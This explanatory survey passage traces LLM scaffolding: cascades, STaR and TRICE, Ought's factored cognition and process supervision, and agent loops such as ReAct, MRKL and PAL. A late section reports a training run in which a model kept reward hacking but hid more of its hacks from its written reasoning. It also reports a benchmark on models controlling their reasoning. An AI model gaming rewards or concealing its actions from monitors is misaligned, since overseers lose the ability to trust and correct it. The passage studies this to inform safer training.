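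In a cascade, the verdict is one more variable, *V*, which equals 1 if the reasoning is valid. Using the verifier means conditioning on *V* = 1. Each thought's weight is then its own probability times the probability that the verifier accepts it. Suppose the verifier accepts thoughts 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.36, 0.105 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total gives the answer 12 a probability of 70 percent, which reverses the result of the vote.

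Cobbe and colleagues picked the solution with the highest verifier score, which differs slightly from conditioning because it ignores how likely the model was to write each solution. If the model writes a flawed solution once in 500 attempts and the verifier mistakenly gives it the top score, that solution will appear, and win, in 18 percent of batches of 100 solutions, 55 percent of batches of 400 and 86 percent of batches of 1,000. Under conditioning, it would never have more than a tiny weight. In the experiments with a verifier of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. They could improve accuracy further by letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote, which takes some account of how often the model reached each answer.

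Dohan and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning with several steps, with a verdict after each. For *N* steps, the quantity to add up is

*p*(*A*, *T*<sub>1:*N*</sub>, *V*<sub>1:*N*</sub> = 1 | *Q*) = [∏<sub>*t*</sub> *p*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub> | *T*<sub>1:*t*−1</sub>, *Q*) × *p*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 | *T*<sub>1:*t*</sub>, *Q*)] × *p*(*A* | *T*<sub>1:*N*</sub>, *Q*).

For each step, the expression in square brackets multiplies the probability of the thought by the probability that the verifier accepts it. Rejection sampling quickly becomes inefficient as the number of steps grows. If half of all thoughts pass at each of five steps, only one run in 32 passes all of them.

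### STaR and learning from missing thoughts

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) is a training method, not scaffolding. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed it to teach a model to reason using questions and answers that came without any reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples to write reasoning for each question. If the reasoning led to the right answer, they kept it. If not, they gave the model the answer as a hint and asked again. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that had reached the right answer, with the hints removed, and repeated the process with the improved model.

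STaR scored 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0 percent.

Dohan and colleagues interpreted STaR as a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a statistical model when some of the data are missing. The method alternates between filling in the missing values with the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. In STaR, the missing values are the thoughts. If the known answer in the earlier example is 15, thought 1 is ruled out and the other two have probabilities of 58 and 42 percent. Keeping only the reasoning that ends in 15 is rejection sampling from this distribution, and the hint is a shortcut for questions where rejection sampling finds no reasoning that reaches the known answer.

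Zelikman and colleagues had instead described their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct answer. The choice of objective matters for hard questions. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, point out that training for the average probability of a right answer weights each question in proportion to the model's current chance of success. A question the model gets right 1 percent of the time counts a fiftieth as much as one it gets right half the time. Training for the average logarithm of the probability, as expectation-maximisation does, removes this bias.

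Phan and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the cascades paper, credited it with the idea of treating thoughts as missing data. Their method, TRICE, stores one piece of reasoning per training question and replaces it whenever the current model writes a new one that reaches the right answer. A refinement lets it also learn from incorrect reasoning. They compared TRICE with STaR and plain rejection sampling. In each case they trained only a set of numbers placed before the prompt of a Google PaLM 2 model and left the model's weights unchanged. The figures below are the percentages of questions answered correctly when a vote among 40 samples decides the answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 difficult tasks.

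| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 65.3 | 87.0 |
| TRICE | 73.1 | 82.3 |

TRICE is the clearest case of the cascade view leading to a new method, and it beat STaR on both tests. But in Phan and colleagues' own results, rejection sampling, a simpler inference method applied to the same view of the problem, did better than TRICE on GSM8K, although they conclude that TRICE outperforms it.

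### Selection-Inference and tools

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) split each step of logical reasoning into two model calls. The selection call picks relevant facts from a list. The inference call receives only those facts and derives a new one, which the program adds to the list before the next round. When asked what colour Greg the lion is, the system first selected the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. In the next round it combined this with the fact that Greg is a lion.

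The inference call never receives the question *Q*, so the model can't jump to an answer and invent reasons for it afterwards. In cascade notation, the call's distribution is *p*(*I* | *S*), where *I* is the new fact and *S* the selection. Creswell and colleagues also found that the model often made up facts when it wrote the selection freely, so they had it score the facts already on the list and took the highest-scoring one. Here again, the model assigns probabilities to strings instead of writing them.

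On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75 percent with this method, 41.32 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and 2.94 percent with plain prompting. A model 40 times larger scored 44.03 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. The plain score makes the gain look larger than it probably was, because the test required an exact match with the expected text. When Creswell and colleagues let the plain 7-billion-parameter model choose from a list of answers, it scored 57.31 percent. Guessing is easier in that format, but much of the difference between the two plain scores must come from trouble producing answers in the right form. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is more informative because both methods had to write out their answers.

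Creswell and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and left open how to decide when to stop. Dohan and colleagues' version prompts the model after each round to say whether to stop, and treats the reply as another random variable. The number of variables therefore differs from run to run. A program with a loop can represent this variation, unlike a fixed diagram of boxes and arrows.

Tools fit easily into a cascade. A calculator is a deterministic function, so the program can call it between two samples from the model. Cobbe and colleagues had already trained their models to write expressions such as "4*2=" in a special notation, and a calculator then supplied the result. The cascade view has a practical limit with tools that Dohan and colleagues do not discuss. Rejection sampling assumes that a program can discard a run as if it had never happened, which is not true if the run had an outside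 effect, such as sending an email.

### Twenty Questions

Dohan and colleagues' only experiment used a task from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two copies of the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA played Twenty Questions. Alice received a secret concept, such as "apple", and Bob had to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The program started each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept" and let the model finish the sentence. If Alice's reply contained the secret word, the program replaced it. A run failed if Bob wrote something that was not a question or had not guessed the concept after ten questions.

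The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts at temperature 1 and reported that the model solved 29 percent of the tasks, but their appendix lists 11 solved concepts, which would be 27.5 percent. Most of these were everyday things such as a cow, a car and shoes, though they also included "love" and "beauty". The failures included "television", "mauve" and "defenestrate".

It is hard to tell how well LaMDA played. Dohan and colleagues do not specify how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. If one success was enough, a concept that Bob guessed in only 2 percent of conversations would have had a 64 percent chance of counting as solved. The program also recorded a success whenever the secret word appeared in a question. In one example, Bob asked whether the concept was an abstract one such as love or happiness, and won because the word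 was "love". Alice also made mistakes, such as confirming in the failed "television" game that the concept was a game.

The experiment also tested very little of the formalism. Dohan and colleagues point out that a cascade could, in principle, condition on Alice saying yes as early as possible and infer which questions Bob should ask. But their program only ran the conversations forwards and rejected the failures, which an ordinary Python loop could have done equally well.

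### Plain code, and the line that continued

Dohan and colleagues called their work a position paper, acknowledged that they had evaluated nothing beyond rejection sampling, and named efficient inference over strings as the core technical problem. They were more optimistic on their project website, where they said the framework made it easy to apply more advanced methods. They released a library, but most people who built chains in the following months had little reason to use it, because the simplest way to run a cascade is to run the chain once from start to finish, which needs no inference software.

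*Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper from Ought, lists cascades alongside Dust and LangChain, two tools for building applications, and a tutorial on writing programs that combine model calls. The tutorial and the tools were for programmers who wanted working software, and they did not require anyone to think about probability distributions. The ideas that spread widely, such as voting and checking answers with a second model, predated the cascade formalism and worked without it.

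Researchers in probabilistic programming took up the problem of inference, and some of them had started earlier. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to work from 2020 as well as to Dohan and colleagues. Their library, LLaMPPL, lets a program sample and condition at every token, so it can intervene inside what would otherwise be a single call.

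One of their examples asks a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. The obvious method is to forbid each token that would break the rule. But the model can then write "mortg", which is still within the limit, and get stuck because the natural continuation is "mortgage". Sequential Monte Carlo avoids such dead ends by developing several partial texts in parallel:

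1. The program extends each text by a token that the rule allows.
2. It multiplies the text's weight by the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens. If allowed tokens had 60 percent of the probability after one text and 1 percent after "mortg", the first text now has 60 times the weight.
3. It drops texts with low weights, copies those with high weights, and continues.

Lew and colleagues' program abandons a bad text after a few tokens and uses the computation for better ones, whereas rejection sampling would finish every text before checking it. They offered demonstrations, not benchmark results. Their method needs the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, while a chain needs only the text the model returns. They used Meta's LLaMA models, which could supply those probabilities. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*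 (2025) builds on their approach.

Writing such a program by hand for each task takes effort and skill. Dohan and colleagues had suggested that software might one day search for a suitable cascade. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the program. In their system, DisCIPL, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the task and writes a program in LLaMPPL, which then controls a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, as it generates the text. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again. On tightly constrained sentences and on puzzles such as planning a trip or keeping to a budget, the small model did better with this help than GPT-4o did alone, and came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. These tasks suit the method because code can check a word count or a budget, but Grand and colleagues had to use another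 language model to judge whether the text made sense.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same ideas to writing code. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* treats code generation as a probabilistic program, in which one program with random variables represents exponentially many ordinary ones. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* tries to identify a program from examples of what it does. There are infinitely many candidate programs, so the exact distribution over them is impossible to compute, and the method instead samples some from a language model and weights them. Inference over strings remains approximate, as it was in 2022, although the approximations have improved.

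### The other meaning of "cascade"

Many papers use "language model cascade" to mean a way to save money. A small, cheap model handles each request first, and a rule decides whether to accept its answer or pass the request to a large, expensive model. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) study such systems in *Language Model Cascades: Token-Level Uncertainty and Beyond*, which is easily confused with the earlier paper because of its title. The money-saving meaning is older, and comes from image recognition systems that date back to at least 2001.

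If the small model costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per request, the large one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the rule passes on a share *D* of requests, the average cost is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *D* × *c*<sub>2</sub>. With costs of 1 and 20 and a fifth of requests passed on, the average is 5, a quarter of the cost of always using the large model. A program that applies such a rule is also a cascade in Dohan and colleagues' sense, since it samples strings and contains an "if" statement. But most of their cascades are not meant to save money, and many use only one model. Gupta and colleagues nonetheless cite the 2022 paper as an example of a cost-saving cascade.

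The hard part is choosing a rule for when to pass a request from the small model to a larger one. A rule that passes on any request where the small model gave its own answer a low probability penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 35 percent and one of 50 tokens only 0.5 percent, though the model was equally confident in each token. Averaging over the tokens tends to overcorrect and pass on short answers instead. It can also hide a single very uncertain token, such as a name, among many easy ones. Gupta and colleagues got better results by training a rule on the whole spread of token probabilities.

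*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) considers choosing between the small and large models for each token instead of each request. The small model's confidence is then a poor guide if it does not reflect which model would predict the next token better. Comparing both models' confidence would be a better guide, but it would require running the large model at every step, which the cascade was meant to avoid.

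## Decomposition as a way to supervise reasoning

Some researchers in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, valued chains more for their visible steps than for any gain in accuracy. They expected that people would eventually be unable to judge a capable model's answers just by reading them. If the model reached its answers through small steps, people could check the steps instead. The nonprofit Ought built scaffolding for this purpose.

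Ought's approach, which it called factored cognition, answers a hard question by breaking it into small, mostly independent sub-questions, so that someone can check each answer separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* connects the idea to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In outline, people record how they handle many narrow tasks, a model learns to imitate them, and a program applies the model repeatedly to questions too large for any one step.

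Ought (2022) gives the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. They search for studies and check whether each one addresses their question, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A reviewer can tell whether one study was randomised without knowing whether iron supplements work.

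### Ought's argument for supervising the process

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought explained the reasoning behind this work in a post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They distinguished outcome-based systems, which are trained as a whole on the quality of their final results, from process-based systems, which are built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly.

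To build a question-answering system, an outcome-based developer would train one network to turn questions into answers, while a process-based developer would train separate networks to write search queries, pick out extracts and summarise them, each from human demonstrations or feedback. Ought placed WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, between the two approaches because the model learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

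The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the short term, process-based systems can help with tasks whose outcomes are unavailable or arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and alignment research. Outcome-based training favours tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.
2. In the long term, outcome-based training rewards whatever scores well, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. If people instead judge each step by whether it does its job, there is no overall score to corrupt.
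3. Developers find it hard to move away from either kind of system once they have committed to it, and harder with outcome-based systems.
4. It is still open which kind the most powerful systems will be.
5. Developers should therefore work on process-based systems now, so that the know-how exists if early advanced systems run into trouble.

Ought called the benefit in the second premise "safety by construction", which is too strong for a system made of language models. Each model learned to predict text by training on a single overall score, and Ought acknowledged that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. Decomposition makes the opaque parts smaller but does not remove them. Training a step on reviewers' ratings also creates a new score that the model can exploit, although reviewers should misjudge a short step less often than a long answer.

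### Tools for writing and inspecting chains

In October 2022, Ought (2022) announced two tools for people who wanted to try this. The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) was an open-source Python library for writing and debugging programs that combine model calls, and the *Factored Cognition Primer* was a tutorial that used it.

ICE recorded the inputs and outputs of every step and displayed them as a tree in a browser. Some programs made thousands of calls, so a user could also list every call to one function and compare them. In another mode, a person typed the answers in place of the model. A designer could use this to check whether a sub-question could be answered from the text in its prompt.

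One of the programs by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, asks about the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. In simplified form, it is:

```
def amplified_answer(question):
    subquestions = ask_subquestions(question)
    subanswers = [answer(q) for q in subquestions]
    notes = list(zip(subquestions, subanswers))
    return answer(question, notes)
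```

The first line defines a function that takes a question. The second prompts the model for two to five sub-questions, each of which must make sense alone, and splits the reply into a list. For creatine, the model returned five, including "What is creatine?" and "How does creatine affect cognition?" The third line answers each sub-question in a separate call, which receives neither the original question nor the other answers. The fourth pairs the sub-questions with their answers. The last prompts the model with these pairs as background information, followed by the original question.

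That makes seven calls. In a single call, the model wrote that creatine improved cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With the notes, it described the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction times and others finding no significant effect.

A reader can see from the recorded steps that this verdict came almost word for word from the answer to one sub-question. Another answer stated without qualification that creatine improved cognition in healthy adults. None of the five answers named a study, so the reader could trace the final answer to its source within the program but would still have to look up the research to check it.

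The program can also give each sub-question its own sub-questions. With five sub-questions per question, two levels take 37 calls and three take 187. In the creatine example, adding the second level changed the answer from "mixed" to "inconclusive".

Another program in the *Primer* tests whether a model can do the checking. It uses a GSM8K problem in which 16 people share eight dozen cookies and get six each. Shown only the correct answer, the model gave it a 7 percent chance of being right. When the model was shown the full solution, this rose to 32 percent. The program then had the model judge each of the four steps separately, assuming the earlier ones were correct, and the probabilities were 76, 57, 51 and 83 percent. The product of these is 18 percent, lower than the 32 percent for the whole solution, even though every step was right.

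Stuhlmüller and colleagues left readers to work out how to become confident in an answer. Much of the problem was the checker's quality. If a model assigned each of four correct steps a 99 percent probability of being correct, the probability that all four were correct would come to about 96 percent.

### Fixing the step that fails

In January 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought reported a larger test in *Iterated Decomposition*. Their method starts with a simple division of a task into steps. The developer runs the program on examples with known answers, uses ICE to find which step caused each failure, changes that step, and repeats.

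They applied it to questions about research papers, which Ought's research assistant, Elicit, already answered in two steps. A small model picked the most relevant paragraph, and text-davinci-002 answered from it. The table compares this baseline with the best program for each task, using papers the team had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
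| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the treatment question, 51 of the baseline's 64 errors were false claims that the paper did not mention something. In all 51, the first step had picked a paragraph without the relevant information. Reppert and colleagues therefore had text-davinci-002 itself judge the paragraphs. For each one, the program measured the probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating that the excerpt did not contain the answer. It kept the paragraphs for which this probability was low and passed them on together. Accuracy rose to 61 percent. Many of the remaining answers were too vague, so the team added expert-written examples to the last prompt, which raised accuracy to 70 percent.

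The gain on this task is less impressive than it looks, because only 56 of the 135 cases had any information to find. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 percent, more than the baseline. The QASPER result is better evidence for the method, because the same two changes raised accuracy from 38 to 55 and then to 69 percent, although the team had developed them on medical papers.

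The placebo task also required the program to decide whether a trial had used a placebo, and accuracy on this part rose from 71 to 98 percent. Part of the program copied how a researcher might reason, listing the groups in the trial, describing each one, and asking whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. The recorded steps showed that this reasoning contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and so returned "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from asking about a placebo in every paragraph and combining the replies. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent, although it described the placebo correctly only 10 percent of the time.

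Without the record, the team could easily have credited the gain to the part that resembled human reasoning. The episode supports Ought's case for visible steps, but also shows that a sensible-looking decomposition may not be what makes a program accurate.

Reppert and colleagues attributed most of their gains to better use of long texts. When they instead put as much of each paper as would fit into one prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 69 percent on detecting placebos and 30 percent on describing them. Part of decomposition's advantage may therefore have come from the model's small context window.

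The study also did not test Ought's first premise. The researchers had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide which steps to change. They showed that visible steps help a developer debug a program, but a developer working on a forecast for 2050 would have no correct answer to compare it with.

Ought was in contact with people who were developing chains for reasons other than supervision. In their paper on cascades, Dohan and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller, along with Tongshuang Wu and Michael Terry, who co-wrote *AI Chains*. They also cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, as a proposal to make a model's hidden variables explicit for interpretability and safety. Reppert and colleagues thank Harrison Chase and Stanislas Polu, who created LangChain and Dust. These acknowledgements are evidence that the groups were in contact, but not of how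 much any group influenced another.

### Tasks that resist division

Ought's programme depends on breaking large tasks into small ones that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem. But many tasks have parts that depend on each other. In the creatine program, the calls that answer sub-questions run at the same time, so the program cannot use one answer to choose a better next question.

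Reppert and colleagues faced a related difficulty, because a paragraph might mention the groups in a trial without indicating which trial. They added a step that inserted the missing context from earlier paragraphs. This step raised accuracy at identifying trials from 55 to 65 percent, but it lowered accuracy at assessing how well participants kept to their treatment from 61 to 54 percent because the additions introduced noise.

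Ought replied that a system could divide tasks as it went along, since a model can learn to divide tasks too. This makes decomposition more flexible, but someone then has to judge whether the model divided the problem well, and that may require understanding the whole problem. Ought also did not think every part of a system had to be process-based. It expected most systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based, and thought small amounts of outcome-based training would be acceptable.

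### Competition from end-to-end training

Ought conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for the final result. This training also changes what the parts do. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game, but that component only has to produce numbers that help the whole system choose good moves. Similarly, a step that began as "find the relevant paragraph" could stop matching that description.

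Vision and language research both started with structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones that worked much better. In 2023, *Iterated Decomposition* described process supervision as temporarily ahead because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one call. It predicted that outcome-based training would overtake process supervision unless the tools for process supervision improved. Reinforcement learning on final results has since become a standard way to train models to reason.

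Ought hoped that process-based systems might resist this pressure by reviewing proposed changes to themselves and rejecting any that made a component's role unclear. A commenter on Ought's post asked why a system's maintainers would build in such a rule when it would reduce performance. The commenter thought lower cost was a likelier advantage, because developers can reuse a general vision component in many robots instead of training a new system for each. Someone replied that a system trained only on outcomes may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which gives its maintainers a practical reason to care how it works. Both are reasons for companies to keep systems modular, but a component can be reusable even if people can't understand it.

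### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Participants in the *AI Chains* study rated chains as more transparent than a plain text box, but a person can read and approve a step that had no effect on the answer. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged this problem with chain-of-thought prompting, where nobody can verify that the model needed the reasoning it wrote. Their remedy was to have one call write the reasoning and give it to a second call that has no other information for working out the answer, so the second call has to rely on the reasoning. Selection-Inference had taken a similar precaution by hiding the question from the call that drew the inference.

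The creatine program lacks this safeguard. Its last call includes the original question, so the model could answer from what it learned in training rather than from the notes. A user can test for this by changing the notes and checking whether the answer changes. Withholding the question would give a stronger guarantee, but many steps need it for context.

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut rather than doing the intended task.

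*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features fairly measure how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 80 of those 126, down from 89 of the original 100, and concealed the other 46, up from 11. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

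This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Before the penalty took effect, the model disclosed almost nine in ten hacks in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning was a useful way to catch them. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result is a warning for Ought's approach, although it does not test that approach directly. Training rewarded Google's model for its solution and penalized it for its reasoning, so the model could score higher by keeping the hack but not mentioning it. A purely process-based system would not reward the solution, but the mixed systems that Ought expected to be common could create the same incentive if they trained on both the steps and the final output.

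A model may also be able to choose what its reasoning reveals. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The ability to control reasoning on request makes concealment more feasible, but it doesn't show that a model conceals anything on its own initiative.

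Some reasoning may never appear as text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step sequence most reasoning models follow. People can still read the text that scaffolding passes between calls, but they will learn less from it if each call does more of the work internally.

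## Letting the model choose the next step: Self-Ask, ReAct and tool calls

In an agent loop, the model can use the result of one step to choose the next, which Ought's creatine program could not do. The model picks an action, such as a search, and code carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The model then picks another action or gives its answer. Researchers and hobbyists built several early versions in 2022, and AI agents still run on this kind of loop.

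### Chain or loop

In a chain, the programmer fixes the steps, whereas in an agent loop the model picks each step after seeing the results so far and decides when to stop. *The Point of LangChain*, a Latent Space podcast interview with LangChain's creator Harrison Chase, describes an agent as a chain of undetermined length, because the model chooses which actions to take and in what order.

The music chatbot from the PromptChainer study is a borderline case, but it is a chain under this definition. The model's output determined which branch ran, but the programmer had written both branches, and neither could gain steps as it ran.

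A program written as a loop is also a chain if it allows only one action, because a programmer could draw it as a fixed sequence (choose an action, run it, answer). The model can search or answer immediately, and it writes its own search query, but after one search it has to answer, even if the result is useless.

With a limit of two actions, the model can respond to a bad result by trying something else. A programmer could in principle still map out every possible path, but the number grows quickly. With two tools and up to six tool calls before the answer, there are 127 possible sequences of tools, not counting differences in what the model types into each one. With that many paths, it is far easier to write one rule for taking a step and let the model choose each step.

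### The loop line by line

In simplified form, the code is:

```
def run(question, max_steps):
    prompt = instructions + examples + question
    for step in range(max_steps):
        text = generate(prompt, stop="Observation:")
        prompt = prompt + text
        action, argument = parse(text)
        if action == "Finish":
            return argument
        result = tools[action](argument)
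        prompt = prompt + "Observation: " + result
    return None
```

The program builds a prompt from instructions, a few solved examples and the question. The model generates text until it produces the stop word "Observation:", and the program then ends the call. Next, the program searches the output for the name of a tool and the text in brackets after it. If the tool is "Finish", the text in brackets is the answer. Otherwise the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

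The stop word is essential because the examples in the prompt contain observations. Without it, the model would write a plausible search result of its own and continue as if it were real. Willison (2022), in *17th October 2022*, notes the same technique in a prompt that had GPT-3 write Python commands. Python's interactive shell labels its results "Out[", so those characters served as the stop word.

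*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "When was the discoverer of Palomar 4 born?", which requires two facts from different pages. The table shows how a loop could answer it, with the search results shortened.

| Written by | Text |
|---|---|
| User | Question: When was the discoverer of Palomar 4 born? |
| Model, call 1 | Thought: I need to find out who discovered Palomar 4, then when that person was born. |
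| Model, call 1 | Action: Search[Palomar 4] |
| Code | Observation: Palomar 4 is a star cluster discovered by Edwin Hubble. |
| Model, call 2 | Thought: The discoverer was Edwin Hubble. I need his year of birth. |
| Model, call 2 | Action: Search[Edwin Hubble] |
| Code | Observation: Edwin Hubble (1889–1953) was an American astronomer. |
| Model, call 3 | Thought: Hubble was born in 1889. |
| Model, call 3 | Action: Finish[1889] |

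The code ignores the lines marked "Thought", but they stay in the prompt, where the model can use them in later calls. The second search depends on a name that isn't in the question. A chain could answer this question by finding a person and then a birth date, but the same chain couldn't determine which of two magazines is older. The loop can handle both questions with the same code.

Every call processes the whole record, which makes long runs expensive. If the instructions and examples take 1,500 tokens and each round adds 100, three calls process 4,800 tokens in total and seven process 12,600.

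### MRKL: a router and its modules

In May 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs described a system that connected a language model to other programs. *MRKL Systems* (pronounced "miracle"; Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of modules and a router, a small neural network that sent each input to the most suitable module. A module could be a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. Inputs that suited none of them went to a general-purpose language model. A developer could add a module by retraining only the router.

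In its simplest form, this is a chain with a classifier branch. The router can also pass one module's output to another, which brings the design closer to a loop, but Karpas and colleagues left routing for a separate discussion. Their experiments address the narrower problem of extracting the right numbers and operations from a sentence and passing them to a calculator.

The system used a version of AI21's Jurassic-1 model with 7 billion parameters, adapted by prompt tuning, which trains only a short set of numbers placed before the prompt. After training on sums of single-digit numbers, the system correctly added every pair in the test, up to nine digits long. GPT-3 had got most five-digit sums wrong without a calculator. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because the system's model only had to copy the numbers into a calculator, which is much easier than adding them. An ordinary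 prompt with ten solved examples also scored 100 percent.

Prompt tuning made a difference when the wording changed. The table shows the percentage of addition problems that each method got right.

| Test | Ten examples in the prompt | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Five-digit numbers written as words | 60 | 99 |
| Nine-digit numbers written as words | 0 | 98 |
| "The sum of 5 and 3 is", after examples phrased as "How much is 5 plus 3?" | 22 | 99 |

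Even the tuned system failed on some combinations of operations. After training on problems with a single operation, it correctly answered only 1 percent of questions such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" The calculator's results were always correct, so every error came from the model giving it the wrong expression. Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers should train a model to use each tool and test it rigorously, because a few examples in a prompt were not reliable enough for a commercial product.

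### Writing code for arithmetic

The best-known demonstrations of that autumn did not follow this advice. On 10 September 2022, Riley Goodside (2022) posted on Twitter a prompt that began by telling GPT-3 that it could not do math. According to a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Goodside next warned the model that it tended to make up specific but wrong answers. He then told it that it now had access to Python, and set out a format with a question, some code, the code's output and an answer.

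GPT-3 wrote the code, but Goodside ran it by hand, pasting it into Python and the result back into the prompt. He acknowledged that the idea wasn't new, but thought that getting the behaviour from instructions alone, without fine-tuning, might be. He also said the same approach worked with Wikipedia and Google searches.

Two days later the AI researcher Sergey Karayev posted a version in which a program ran the code automatically. The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python* reports that this version could do exact arithmetic and fetch current stock prices from the internet. Goodside and Karayev both warned people not to run such code on their own computers, because the model could also write a command that erased the hard drive. A chain that only passes text between prompts doesn't carry this risk.

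In these demonstrations the model wrote code once and then answered, so they were chains by the definition above. Nobody had measured how often they worked. *PAL* (November 2022) turned the idea into a method that researchers could test. The model writes its reasoning as comments in a Python program, with a line of code for each step, and the interpreter's result is the answer. The solved examples in the prompt leave out the final answers so that the model learns to write a program rather than guess the result.

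*Augmented Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues at Meta, lists *PAL* at 72.0 percent on GSM8K word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting with code-davinci-002 scored 63.1 percent, or 65.4 percent with a calculator to correct the arithmetic.

### Self-Ask and the compositionality gap

In October 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a prompting method called Self-Ask and used a measurement to explain why it might help. A model may answer two factual questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* gives the example of asking who was president of the United States when superconductors were discovered. A model could correctly give 1911 as the year of the discovery and William Howard Taft as the president in 1911, but still name someone else when asked the combined question.

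Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions where the model gets both parts right but the whole wrong) ÷ (questions where it gets both parts right).

If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40 percent.

They found that the gap did not narrow as GPT-3 models got larger. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. This suggested that scale alone would not solve the problem, but that a different way of prompting the models might.

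Results for newer models are more mixed. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 percent for the largest (405 billion), but it was no smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the largest model than for the 70-billion-parameter model. Models trained to reason before answering did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, although Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that they could not tell what caused the difference in a proprietary model.

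Models seem to combine facts much more reliably when they write down the intermediate one. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) used questions designed so that a model could not guess the answer from familiar associations. When GPT-4o knew the individual facts, it combined them successfully 92.8 percent of the time if it wrote out its reasoning, but 7.6 percent of the time if it had to answer directly.

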